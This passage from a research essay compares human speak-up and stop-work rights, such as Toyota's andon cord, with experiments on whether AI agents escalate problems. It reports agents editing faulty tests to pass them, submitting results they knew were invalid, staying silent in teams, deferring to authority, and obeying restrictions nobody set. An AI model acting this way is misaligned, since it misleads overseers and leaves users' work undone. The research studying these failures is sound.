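A pull is therefore a call for help, and it stops production only if the help isn't enough. A reader's comment on Toyota UK Magazine quotes the website of Toyota's Kentucky plant to correct the common belief that every pull stops the line.

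In the BBC report *The triumph of lean production*, Schifferes (2007) described a worker at that plant, in Georgetown, who noticed a badly fitted seatbelt and pulled the cord. Five workmates gathered round, found the cause and fixed it. Workers at Georgetown pulled the cord 2,000 times a week, compared with twice a week at Ford's brand-new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan.

If Georgetown ran ten shifts a week, its 2,000 weekly pulls would average 200 per shift. IndustryWeek's *Toyota Alters Face Of Production* reports that lines there commonly stopped hundreds of times per shift. The two figures don't match exactly, since many pulls never stop the line, but by either figure this was an everyday event.

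Neither plant's figure is a use rate, because nobody counted the problems that workers saw. Still, a difference in problems alone could explain the gap only if Dearborn had a thousandth as many as Georgetown, which is hard to believe of a new factory. More plausibly, Ford's workers dealt with some problems by calling someone over or fixing a part later, without pulling the cord. The BBC report also leaves out who counted the pulls and how the plants compared in size.

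Schifferes blamed "generations of mistrust" between Ford's workers and managers. Jeff Liker, co-author of a book on Toyota's culture, gave a fuller account to the consultant Mark Graban, whose Lean Blog post *2,000 vs. 2* (2007) now includes it. Liker said Ford had prepared for a couple of years with former Toyota staff. It created team leaders, trained them in problem-solving, and kept them off assembly work so that they could respond when workers pulled the cord.

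Ford's finance department then compared Dearborn with Kentucky Truck, which built the same family of trucks without team leaders. The department said it would eliminate the team leader role unless it was shown to be worthwhile, and Ford later eliminated it. Liker also blamed the plant's seniority rules and its history of poor relations with management. He believes the system would have worked with more time, but says he can't prove it.

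This suggests that a cord is of little use if nobody responds when someone pulls it. But we don't know when the team leaders were removed, so workers may have been pulling the cord only twice a week while the leaders were still there. In that case, mistrust would be the better explanation. An anonymous employee of Hino, a truck maker owned by Toyota, described a similar problem in 2019, when team leaders were so busy filling in for missing workers that they weren't really available to help.

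Japanese culture is a poor explanation for Toyota's success with the cord. The Georgetown workers were in Kentucky. Lean Blog (2012) also reports the view that Japanese workers are often reluctant to speak up because they value harmony, so the cord makes speaking up easier for them too.

### Why pulling the cord is easier than stopping a job

Workers at Georgetown pulled the cord routinely, so they didn't have to decide whether a problem was serious enough for a dramatic gesture. A worker who pulls it once an hour is also unlikely to be seen as a troublemaker.

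Help also arrived quickly. Lean Blog (2014) describes team leaders reaching the worker within seconds. Speaking up therefore gets the worker help, whereas using a stop-work policy often leads to an investigation. The quick response also shows that someone is listening, which counters the belief that speaking up is futile.

The worker also doesn't have to persuade anyone. Pulling the cord means only that something looks wrong, and the team leader has to come whether or not they agree. At Richmond, an employee who wanted to rethink the job had to persuade several managers during an emergency. Setting shutdown criteria in advance could remove some of that burden in a refinery.

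Finally, the work can usually get done another way. The team leader can help finish the step, and Toyota sometimes lets a car continue with a fault, such as one in the steering wheel, that staff can repair at the end of the line. The Australian water crews similarly handed jobs to better-equipped colleagues, but carried on with urgent jobs when no other crew was free. This contrast is useful because both responses came from the same workforce.

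The invented crane example shows why these features might matter together. The worker kept quiet despite his written right because the personal drawbacks of speaking up came to 40 points, including ten for delaying the crew and ten for having to justify himself. If stopping were quick and routine enough to remove both, the drawbacks would fall to 20 points. Speaking up was worth 30 points to him, so he would then do it, even with the same grumpy foreman.

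The comparison with Ford can't show which feature matters most, because the plants differed in several ways. The cord may also work well mainly because each stop loses a car plant only seconds or minutes of production. Shutting down a refinery's crude unit takes hours, and workers who call for help over a loose seatbelt every day may still hesitate to halt something that expensive.

### Combining several remedies

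*The Silent Treatment* argued that hospitals need to use several influences at once, such as skills, encouragement from colleagues and rewards, and claimed that combining four or more can increase success as much as tenfold. Two of the researchers worked for VitalSmarts, which sold training based on this model, and both had helped write the article cited for the claim.

The tenfold figure can't refer to the share of nurses who speak up fully, because that share was already 31 percent for dangerous shortcuts and could only slightly more than triple before reaching 100 percent. The figure may instead describe how often change programmes succeed.

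Their example is Spectrum Health, a hospital group in Michigan that worked with VitalSmarts on hand hygiene. Staff took responsibility for their colleagues' hygiene as well as their own, and thanked anyone who reminded them. Compliance rose from just above 60 percent to 97 percent. If accurate, that is an impressive change, but the article gives no count of the reminders and describes no comparison group, so staff might have washed their hands more because managers were paying attention. The rise from 10 to 32 percent in the Silence Kills surveys doesn't show what works either, because it isn't tied to any particular remedy.

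Combining remedies still makes sense, because someone has to recognise a hazard before a manager can help with it, and a course can't make the manager respond. But people who sold such combinations produced most of the evidence that they work better than single remedies.

### Ranking the remedies by evidence

The table is ordered roughly from the strongest study designs to the weakest. It includes short briefings during surgery, which *Feeling better informed and more confident to speak up* (2026) tested by comparing staff before and after the briefings began.

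| Remedy | Best type of evidence | What was measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speak-up training | Randomised trial and other controlled studies | Behaviour in simulations | Mixed |
| Messages of support from leaders, with action plans | Study with a control group | Survey scores and lists of behaviours | Improved |
| Briefings during surgery | Before and after | How easy staff found speaking up | Improved for three of four staff groups, but not residents |
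| Several influences combined | Before and after, reported by the seller | Hand hygiene | Large improvement |
| Independent guardians | Yearly counts | Cases raised | Fivefold rise, with slightly lower confidence among staff |
| A cord with help on call | News report and personal accounts | Cord pulls at two plants | 2,000 a week against two |

The remedy with the best evidence may not be the one that works best, because some remedies are easier to test than others. Researchers can test training by teaching half of a group and observing everyone in a simulator the same afternoon. It is much harder to run a randomised trial of reorganising a factory so that someone answers every call within seconds.

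An employer choosing now should probably prioritize responding quickly and helpfully to people who raise problems over running another training course. Fair tests of training have produced inconsistent results, while a quick, helpful response addresses several of the reasons people give for staying quiet. The evidence for this judgment is weak, so the employer should also count problems and responses before and after the change.

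## Do AI agents raise problems when they are allowed to?

AI agents often don't report problems they notice, even when they have written permission to do so. In an experiment on eight models, agents filed a report in about 44 percent of the cases where their own words showed they had found the fault. Behaviour varies widely with the model and the wording of the instructions, and some models instead hand back work they could have done.

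Here, an AI agent counts as "noticing" a fault if it mentions the fault in its visible reasoning, messages or code comments. Researchers can check these more easily than a nurse's memory of last month, but this measure still misses some cases because models don't write down everything that affects what they do.

### What the permission consists of

According to the AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* entry, Anthropic's programming agent needs the user's permission to run shell commands, edit files or read files outside the folder where it started, and the user can stop it at any time. Those are the user's powers over the agent. The agent also asks for clarification as needed, which is closer to an escalation right because the agent decides when to ask. Anthropic says in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that it trains Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous. This covers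 less than a speak-up right does, because an ambiguous task isn't necessarily dangerous or faulty.

Researchers have given agents broader rights in experiments. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) gave coding agents a tool for reporting to a human oversight team. To file a report, an agent had to name the type of issue, assess it, list what it had tried and recommend an action to the reviewer. The instructions described escalation as "a normal and expected part of responsible operation". In one version, agents *should* report if they couldn't produce a correct solution. In another, they *must* escalate if finishing the task would break a written policy. The "must" version makes the right a duty, as many stop-work policies do.

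A subagent also needs a route to someone who can help. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) built teams in which an AI orchestrator divided a job among eight coding agents. Each coder could contact the orchestrator but not the other coders, and no human took part during the run, so a coder's concern could get no further than the orchestrator. The researchers' software lets a developer choose which agents each agent can contact, so a subagent's isolation is a design decision.

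### A rule for when to escalate

An agent that escalated every doubt would save nobody any work. DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, propose that an agent should hand a decision to a human when:

chance of error × cost of an error > cost of the human's time

Suppose an agent is 85 percent confident, an error would cost 10 and the human's time would cost 1. The chance of error is 15 percent, and 0.15 × 10 = 1.5, which is more than 1, so the agent should escalate. If an error cost only 4, the left side would be 0.6 and the agent should go ahead. In general, it should escalate whenever its confidence is below

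1 − (cost of the human's time ÷ cost of an error)

which is 90 percent in the first case and 75 percent in the second.

The rule works only if the agent's confidence is accurate. An agent that is right 85 percent of the time but believes it is right 95 percent of the time will calculate an expected loss of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 and go ahead, because that is less than the loss of 1 from asking. The true expected loss is 0.15 × 10 = 1.5, so it should have asked. An underconfident agent makes the opposite mistake and wastes the human's time with unnecessary questions.

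The decision rule for people in an earlier section weighed the harm avoided against the speaker's own trouble. This rule leaves out trouble for the speaker, because both of the losses it weighs fall on the human. It also assumes that the human is available and always decides correctly, though the cases of the engineers at Richmond and the managers of an NHS trust suggest that people sometimes decide wrongly.

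### How cautious different models are

DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on decisions that people had already made. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would keep a booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or pass the decision to a human.

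In most runs, the researchers also told the model how accurate a simple statistical rule had been in similar cases. For example, lenders had approved 91 percent of applicants with a credit score above 700. By comparing cases with different accuracies, the researchers could estimate the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time. The last column below shows how many times worse an error would have to be than taking up the human's time to justify that threshold.

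| Model | Accuracy at which it escalated half the time | Cost of an error that would justify this |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

GPT-5-mini behaved as if an error were about twice as bad as bothering someone, and GPT-5-nano, from the same family, as if it were eleven times as bad. Bigger models weren't consistently more or less cautious. According to the straight line that the researchers fitted to the results, the last two models would have handed over most decisions even when they were certain to be right.

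The prompts in these runs didn't mention costs, so none of these thresholds was wrong. But the same sentence, "you may escalate", led different models to behave very differently. The numbers are probably out of date, since these models are much weaker than the current best.

Most of the models also overrated their own accuracy. The researchers removed the information about the statistical rule and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. Of 304 combinations of model and type of case, 201 (66 percent) were overconfident. A model's average can hide large errors on particular types of case. GPT-5-mini appeared to estimate its accuracy at 80 percent on average, close to the true 78, but it underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 points on some loan decisions and overestimated it by up to 27 points on some Wikipedia comments. These estimates are inferred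 from behaviour, so a model that escalates for some other reason, such as the sensitivity of the topic, would look underconfident.

### What improved their decisions

DiSorbo and Ju then told two of the models that a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating. They also tried letting the models reason longer. The table gives the share of decisions that matched the cost rule.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
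|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Telling Qwen the costs barely helped unless it could also reason through them. More reasoning without the stated costs didn't help either, because the model made better predictions but escalated less.

Fine-tuning, which means further training on examples, gave the best results when the prompt contained the accuracy figure. The researchers trained Qwen on worked calculations of the expected cost, and it then made almost perfect decisions, even on film preferences, which they had left out of the training. But it only had to copy the figure and multiply. When the researchers removed the figure, the model made one up, usually between 75 and 85 percent, and its decisions at a cost ratio of four were right only 48 to 68 percent of the time. The training had taught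 it the arithmetic but not how to tell when it was likely to be wrong, which is harder and is what an agent has to do at work.

### Flagging a task that can't be done

A coding agent usually has to make a program pass a set of tests. If the tests are wrong, it can report the fault or cheat, for instance by editing the tests. Deliberately giving an agent faulty tests is therefore a good way to check whether it reports problems.

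In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered tests to contradict the written task, so that an agent could pass only by cheating. They told the agents to stop and explain if they found a flawed test. On realistic software repairs with contradictory tests, OpenAI's GPT-5 still cheated 54 percent of the time and its o3 model 49 percent.

However, the agents had no proper way to stop. An agent that failed got feedback and had to keep going. When the researchers let agents submit a phrase that flagged the task for a human and ended the run at once, cheating fell to 9 percent for GPT-5 and 12 percent for o3, but it fell much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Zhong and colleagues measured how often agents cheated, not how often they flagged tasks, so these figures don't show how often agents used the option. They do suggest that an instruction to stop has little effect if the agent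 can't act on it.

The wording of the prompt also had a large effect. On shorter programming problems, GPT-5 cheated more than 85 percent of the time when the prompt only told it not to change the tests, and 1 percent of the time when the prompt also told it to stop and explain if a test was flawed. With that added instruction, o3 still cheated 33 percent of the time.

### Gomez's test of a reporting tool

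Gomez measured the effect of giving agents a way to report problems separately from the effect of a rule against cheating. Eight models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, worked on nine programming problems whose tests had naturally occurring faults. Most of the tests rejected some correct answers. Each model tried each problem five times in each condition, or 360 attempts per condition in total. The table shows how often the agents cheated.

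| | No reporting tool | Reporting tool |
|---|---|---|
| No written policy | 23.6% | 15.0% |
| Written policy against cheating | 9.7% | 5.3% |

The policy reduced cheating more than the tool did, and the two together reduced it most. With both, six of the eight models stopped cheating entirely, and only the two Gemini models continued. Adding the tool to the policy lowered the cheating rate from 9.7 to 5.3 percent. If all the attempts were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 40. But the attempts repeated the same nine problems, so they weren't independent, and the tool's added effect is less certain than that figure suggests.

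The baseline of 23.6 percent is also probably a little high. Gomez screened 14 models, kept those that cheated in at least 8 percent of their baseline attempts, and then used those same attempts as the comparison. Some models will have passed the screen only because they happened to cheat more than usual in those attempts. Cheating is also defined strictly, and includes 70 attempts in which the agent edited a test file but still submitted a correct solution.

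Agents with only the tool used it in 16.4 percent of attempts, and agents that also had the policy used it in 26.4 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for about a quarter of the uses in the second group. It reported a fault in more than half of its attempts and cheated in another quarter of them.

These percentages understate how willing agents were to report, because some of them never noticed the fault. Gomez had another model read the agents' reasoning and comments. This monitor found that the agent had correctly identified the fault in 275 of the 720 attempts with the tool. Agents filed 153 accurate reports, including 73 in attempts where the monitor had found no sign that the agent had identified the fault. Adding those 73 attempts to the 275 gives 348 in which the agent identified the fault, and agents reported it in 44 percent of them. Counting only the monitor's 275 attempts, agents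 reported the fault in 80, or 29 percent.

The true rate could be lower than 44 percent if some agents noticed the fault without writing it down. But the tool was mainly for agents that couldn't produce a correct solution, and about half of the attempts did produce one. An agent that saw a broken test but still solved the problem properly and submitted its answer arguably had no need to escalate, although a helpful colleague would have mentioned the test.

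Agents could also have mentioned the fault in their submitted answers without using a tool. The monitor found concerns in 44.3 percent of 1,800 attempts, some of which included only a brief instruction not to cheat, but only 11.8 percent of the answers disclosed a concern. Most of these disclosures came from attempts with the reporting tool, whose automatic receipt suggested adding a comment. Failure to notice the fault therefore explains only some of the agents' silence. *BAITBENCH* (2026) found a similar pattern in machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts, where agents frequently submitted results they recognised as invalid. Prompting agents to care about validity reduced cheating by only 6.2 percentage points, and 57.1 percent of runs across the benchmark involved cheating.

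Gomez's prompts not only offered agents a channel but also advised them that escalating was always preferable to gaming the tests. Permission alone might have had less effect. The agents also worked alone and got the same receipt every time, so unlike many of the Irish doctors in an earlier section, they could not learn from experience that their reports went unread.

### One instruction can displace another

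Small changes in a prompt can determine whether an agent escalates. *The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026) gave agents seven of the impossible software repairs from *ImpossibleBench* and a choice of seven actions, one of which was to escalate to a human. A message at the start told the agents that the tests contradicted each other, so they didn't have to discover it. The table shows how many attempts included an escalation under two sets of instructions, with the same tools.

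| | Zhang's own instructions | Instructions adapted from *ImpossibleBench* |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 7 | 0 of 4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3 of 6 | 0 of 2 |

The samples are tiny, but Fable's attempts would split this cleanly by chance only about one time in 1,700. The adapted instructions told agents to stop if they found a flawed test, and Fable seems to have followed them. However, the two prompts also differed in other ways, and Zhang didn't test the instruction to stop separately. No agent in the table edited the forbidden tests, so none of this was cheating.

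Still, a stop is a poor substitute for a report. Under the adapted instructions, an agent also used the "stop" action to indicate that it had finished, so someone counting actions couldn't tell a completed repair from an abandoned one. An empty stop-work log has the same problem.

GPT-5.6 Sol rarely escalated under either prompt. This may be less of a failure than it looks, because a message that already describes the contradiction gives an agent some reason to think the human knows about it.

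### Subagents and the rest of the team

Escalation gets harder when several agents share a job. Srinivasan and colleagues compared single agents with nine-agent teams, using five Claude models and about 30 runs for each combination of model and set-up. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less.

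No program could treat enough of the sepsis patients and stay within budget. The test set had 100 patients, 28 with sepsis. Treating 27 of the sepsis patients at $4,000 each and discharging everyone else at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents had to decide whether to miss patients or overspend. The second task, a news recommender, had a similar conflict between avoiding misinformation and attracting views.

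Teams usually gave up more safety than a single agent did. The table shows the difference in percentage points for sepsis cases caught and for misinformation kept out of the top 50 articles.

| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | −59 | −3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −36 | −17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −35 | −12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | −14 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | −5 | −15 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other, so a good result on one task is little guarantee of a good result on another.

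The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, which is also part of the bystander effect in people. Each coder worked on its own module and might never run the whole program on real patients. On average, at least one agent observed the harm in only 27 percent of ordinary team runs on the sepsis task and 7 percent on the news task. When agents did observe it, they were less likely to try to fix it than an agent working alone. Some said another agent should deal with it, some argued it didn't need fixing, and others signed off on their part without saying anything.

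When the analysis accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, seen the harm and tried to fix it, 84 percent of the sepsis gap disappeared. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because the researchers randomly assigned the team structures but not these behaviours. The model that classified the behaviours also had access to each run's outcome, although it had to support every judgment with a quotation. On the news task, the same behaviours accounted for only 16 percent of the gap.

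One arm of the experiment closely resembles a written escalation duty for subagents. Coders had to take any safety concern to the project manager, which would decide what to do. This did not eliminate the gap on the sepsis task. The rule has no effect in runs where no agent has a concern to report. The manager also had no tools for editing the team's files, only for reading them, which limited how it could respond.

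Naming a safety lead worked better on sepsis. The manager made one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system and let it change any file. Averaged over the five models, the share of cases caught was 26 percentage points higher than with an ordinary team, compared with 24 points higher for a single agent. A written safety specification from the manager added 15 points, and using both added 32. On the news task, the lead alone added about 1.5 points, which is indistinguishable from no effect, and using both added 8.5.

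The lead's success isn't really evidence for escalation rights, because the lead had both the job of looking for problems and the power to fix them, so it didn't have to persuade anyone. The lead was more like a Toyota team leader than a deckhand with a stop-work card. Group chat, which let every agent raise a problem with all the others, helped with some models but was unreliable overall.

Zhang's three-agent teams also show that a shared channel isn't enough to get agents to raise problems. Teams of three copies of GPT-5.6 Sol diagnosed the contradictory tests in 14 of 21 runs but never escalated the contradiction to a human. In one run they escalated ten times, always about a malfunctioning editing tool. Teams that mixed Sol with Fable and Gemini made the diagnosis in 19 of 21 runs and escalated 23 times. Sol often found the problem and Fable tended to report it, so the mixed teams may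 have escalated more simply because they included Fable.

### Problems that last for weeks

A personal assistant may have to remember an unanswered question for days, whereas coding tests are over in minutes. *OptionWorld* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI systems as assistants in eight simulated lives of 60 days each. The assistants had to find and resolve 192 problems, such as an insurer demanding a premium that bank records showed as paid. They could contact people, ask for approval and carry out authorised steps.

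The benchmark recorded when an assistant had correctly identified a problem in time and whether it then took an acceptable step. Dividing the second figure by the first gives something like a use rate:

| System | Problems identified in time | Acted on | Share of identified problems acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra (OpenAI) | 77.8% | 68.6% | 88% |
| Gemini | 48.1% | 37.5% | 78% |
| Qwen | 54.3% | 40.8% | 75% |
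| Fable | 54.9% | 40.6% | 74% |
| DeepSeek | 78.1% | 57.1% | 73% |
| Grok | 50.2% | 28.0% | 56% |

The steps included corrections and payments as well as questions, so they cover more than escalation. Astra also ran in different software from the other five systems. Even so, every system left some problems alone after correctly identifying them, and Grok left 128 of 289.

Zhang and colleagues then classified 1,936 failures by their main cause. The most common was missing or unconnected information, at 30.2 percent. In 21.3 percent, the assistant failed to take an available action or to adjust one that wasn't working, and in 18.9 percent it obeyed a restriction that nobody had set. Failing to take or adjust an action accounted for 47.7 percent of Grok's failures. Self-imposed restrictions accounted for 29.8 percent of Qwen's failures and 2.4 percent of Astra's.

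A Qwen assistant, for example, asked for a rent review on day 19 and was rejected on the grounds that its evidence didn't match the procedure. It guessed that another record was missing and wrote itself a note to retry when the record arrived. On day 24 it was still waiting, although the rejection hadn't mentioned a missing record. On day 10, a Gemini assistant tried to ask about two clashing appointments, but the contact was unavailable. By day 15 the contact was available and there was a week left, but the assistant never asked again. Its one attempt would count as speaking up in some of the hospital surveys.

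The researchers were able to fix one such restriction. They gave another Qwen model a note that wrongly banned contact with the people involved. With the note unchanged, the model made a permitted inquiry in 5 of 60 trials, and rewording the ban without changing its meaning raised this only to 8. When they corrected the note to say that the model could ask questions but not make commitments, it asked in all 60. Where contact really was forbidden, it made no attempt in 360 trials. The model had stayed silent because the note misstated what it was allowed to do, which is much easier to fix than a worker's fear of a foreman.

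### How often agents stop to ask in ordinary use

Anthropic has published the largest set of data from real work. It compared 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by the complexity of the goal and found that Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. Cosmic, a software vendor, gives the figures for the most complex goals as 16.4 percent of turns for Claude's questions and 7.1 percent for human interruptions. (A turn is the work Claude does between one stop and the next.)

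Most of the questions were ordinary project business. Anthropic used Claude to sort the reasons that Claude had stopped:

| Reason | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

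None of these categories is specifically for warnings that the task itself is unsafe or mistaken. Some warnings may be among the requests for approval or in the remaining 8 percent. Warnings may also be rare because most of the work is harmless. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 percent of actions by agents using its public API were irreversible.

These figures count the questions Claude asked, but not how many turns needed one. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as a planning mode affect the count. The sessions also had a person at the keyboard who could answer, unlike a subagent working under an orchestrator overnight. The study doesn't report separately on subagents.

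### Asking too much

Some agents ask for guidance when they should act on their own. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six agents for two weeks with email accounts, a chat channel to their owners and tools for scheduling their own work. The agents readily resorted to asking for detailed instructions, even when their owners had told them to act alone. Faulty scheduling software may explain part of this, but the researchers saw the same pattern after fixing it.

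The same agents didn't reliably recognise when a task was beyond them and should be handed over. An agent can ask many questions and still miss the important ones, so a high rate of escalation doesn't prove good judgment, and neither does a large number of stop-work forms.

In other cases, frequent escalation is reasonable. DiSorbo and Ju also gave six models ethical dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save, and the models passed between 68 and 100 percent of them to a human. Few people would want a model to make those decisions alone. Escalating hotel bookings that often would cause more trouble than it prevented.

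To learn whether agents raise false alarms, researchers need to let them report problems on sound tasks as well as faulty ones. Zhong and colleagues did this and found that agents with the option to flag a task did slightly worse on the original, solvable repairs, presumably because they gave up on some of them. Gomez found that 153 of 154 reports named the real fault, but agents had the reporting tool only on faulty problems. Gomez tested nine sound problems without the tool, so the experiment can't show how often agents would have reported a fault that wasn't there.

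## What follows for giving AI subagents a written right to escalate?

The human evidence suggests that a developer shouldn't count on a written escalation right until someone has checked that subagents use it. The argument has four steps:

1. People who hold a written right to speak up or stop work often don't use it.
2. They stay quiet for reasons that researchers can identify.
3. Some of those reasons have counterparts in AI subagents.
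4. A written right alone therefore shouldn't count as a working safeguard for subagents.

The first step holds as long as "often" doesn't mean "usually". Industrial workers said they stepped in on 39 percent of the unsafe acts they saw, but staff in the Swiss rehabilitation clinics voiced roughly three quarters of their concerns. The second step is less well supported, because most of the reasons come from people's own accounts of why they stayed silent.

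The fourth step doesn't depend entirely on the third. The direct tests would support it even if agents had nothing in common with nurses or deckhands, since the agents in Gomez's experiment reported fewer than half of the faults they identified. The human record is more useful for suggesting why agents might not escalate and what to try in response. The conclusion is also modest, because a right that agents use only sometimes can still do some good.

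### Which human reasons carry over

| Why people stay quiet | Possible counterpart in a subagent | Support for the counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| They don't notice the problem | It doesn't detect the problem | Direct tests |
| They defer to a superior | It follows an orchestrator or a supposed expert | Direct tests, but rarely of escalation itself |
| They want to finish the job | Its instructions favour getting things done | One field incident |
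| They leave it to someone else | It treats the problem as another agent's | Controlled experiment |
| They expect nothing to change | It remembers reports that nobody answered | Analogy |
| They fear for their job or friendships | None obvious, though training might act similarly | Mostly analogy |

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested whether agents notice problems partway through a job. They put three to five gaps in the instructions for each of 300 programming and database tasks. For example, one database question included the phrase "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Agents could ask a simulated colleague, who answered only questions aimed at one of the gaps. To complete the task, agents had to resolve every gap.

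| Model | Database gaps it asked about | Database questions that hit a gap | Programming gaps it asked about | Programming questions that hit a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14% | 55% | 24% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23% | 54% | 27% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59% | 36% | 36% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61% | 54% | 35% | 26% |

These models solved 86 to 91 percent of the database tasks within three attempts when they had full information from the start, and 5 to 39 percent when they had to ask for what was missing. The GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing. Claude sometimes noticed and carried on, which is much closer to silence in the strict sense. In 45 percent of what the researchers classed as its alignment failures, it acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

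The gaps were missing details rather than dangers, and newer models have replaced all four, so these percentages don't apply directly to today's subagents. But a right to escalate can't help an agent that doesn't notice the problem. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. When an agent decides whether to hand over a task by estimating its own chance of success, the main failure is being confidently wrong.

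Agents can also defer to a superior, sometimes because of a single line in a prompt. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) passed a medical case along a chain of five agents. The second agent recommended the treatment that the guidelines supported, and the third, playing a biased senior clinician, recommended the wrong one. The final plan was correct in all ten runs. When the researchers told the last two agents that the clinician was highly experienced, the plan was wrong in all ten runs, even though they also warned the agents that authorities can be wrong.

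This was one scenario, and the fourth agent had little scope to object because its job was limited to checks such as allergies and doses. But *Belief in Authority* (2026) also found that role labels alone could produce a bias towards authority. *Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the models tested carried out harmful tasks more often when one agent delegated to another than when an agent worked alone, although Claude did so less often.

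A subagent may also put an immediate request ahead of a standing rule. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on office work governed by company handbooks of 20 to 124 pages. In several tasks, the correct final step was to stop without taking the requested action and notify a designated person. Some agents instead obeyed a plausible but unauthorised request, and some performed a required check and then acted against its result. The best of 30 model configurations met every requirement in 36.2 percent of trials. The remaining trials include all kinds of mistakes, not only failures to stop, but they give reason to doubt that an agent will reliably follow a sentence deep in a long policy.

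Agents don't always give in to others, though. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), the six models that most reliably solved the tasks conformed to a group 10.4 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for people in Solomon Asch's 1951 experiment. But models conformed most on the hardest tasks, where they most need to escalate.

Subagents' instructions can push them to finish, even though subagents don't get tired or want to go home. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent that had a general instruction to be resourceful before asking and a specific one not to install a certain tool. After reading routine content that made the general instruction more prominent, the agent acted against the specific one. This is a single incident, and the explanation is the paper's interpretation.

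There is stronger evidence that agents leave problems to one another. Srinivasan and colleagues use the term "silent passthrough" in their instructions for classifying agents' behaviour, to describe an agent that sees harm, says nothing and signs off. They also told every coding agent that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system, but on the sepsis task this didn't close the gap between teams and single agents. People in groups hold back in a similar way, though the cause in agents may be different.

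It is less certain that subagents would hold back reports because reporting seems futile. A subagent that starts every task with no memory can't learn that nobody reads its reports, but one with long-term memory could. A developer could test this by leaving some reports unanswered and checking whether the agent then reports less often.

A subagent has no job or friendship to lose, so people's fear of losing them has no obvious counterpart. But training might similarly discourage a subagent from stopping if it rewards finishing and gives nothing for a justified stop. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) points out that a common training method gives a model 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If stopping also earns 0, a guess with a 5 percent chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, so any guess that might be right scores better on average than stopping.

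The same paper found that leading models rarely declined to answer even when a mistake carried a penalty of 100. If a correct answer is worth 1 and declining is worth 0, answering is worthwhile only when the model is more than 99 percent likely to be right (100 ÷ 101), so the models seem to have been less cautious than they should have been. This finding is about answering questions, so we can only infer that the same training makes subagents less likely to raise a concern.

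Agents can also imitate people's fear of standing out. YS (2026), in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, assigned agents a private objection to a group norm, told them that they wanted to fit in, and suggested that everyone else agreed with the norm. Depending on the model, 64 to 94 percent of them then made neutral or supportive remarks in the group. Without those two additions, the range was still 52 to 92 percent. These agents were playing people, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary coding agents, but it is a reason for developers not to give subagents a personality that wants to be liked.

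### The case against relying on the analogy

With AI agents, a developer can do something like retraining a whole workforce overnight or making 10,000 copies of its most outspoken worker, neither of which an employer can do. The developer can also run thousands of tests before giving the agents real work.

Training can make agents better at judging when to ask for help. Trinh and colleagues trained a Qwen model by giving it 0.3 points for a question that identified a gap, taking away 0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one, and rewarding it for the share of gaps it found. The model asked better questions and completed more of the tasks it hadn't seen in training. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa. *Abstain-R1* (2026) similarly found that training models to decline unanswerable questions worked better than making them larger. Courses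 that teach people to speak up have a less consistent record.

This is a good reason to expect developers can fix much of the problem. It doesn't show that a written right is enough on its own, because a developer who trains agents to escalate and measures the result is relying on the training and measurements.

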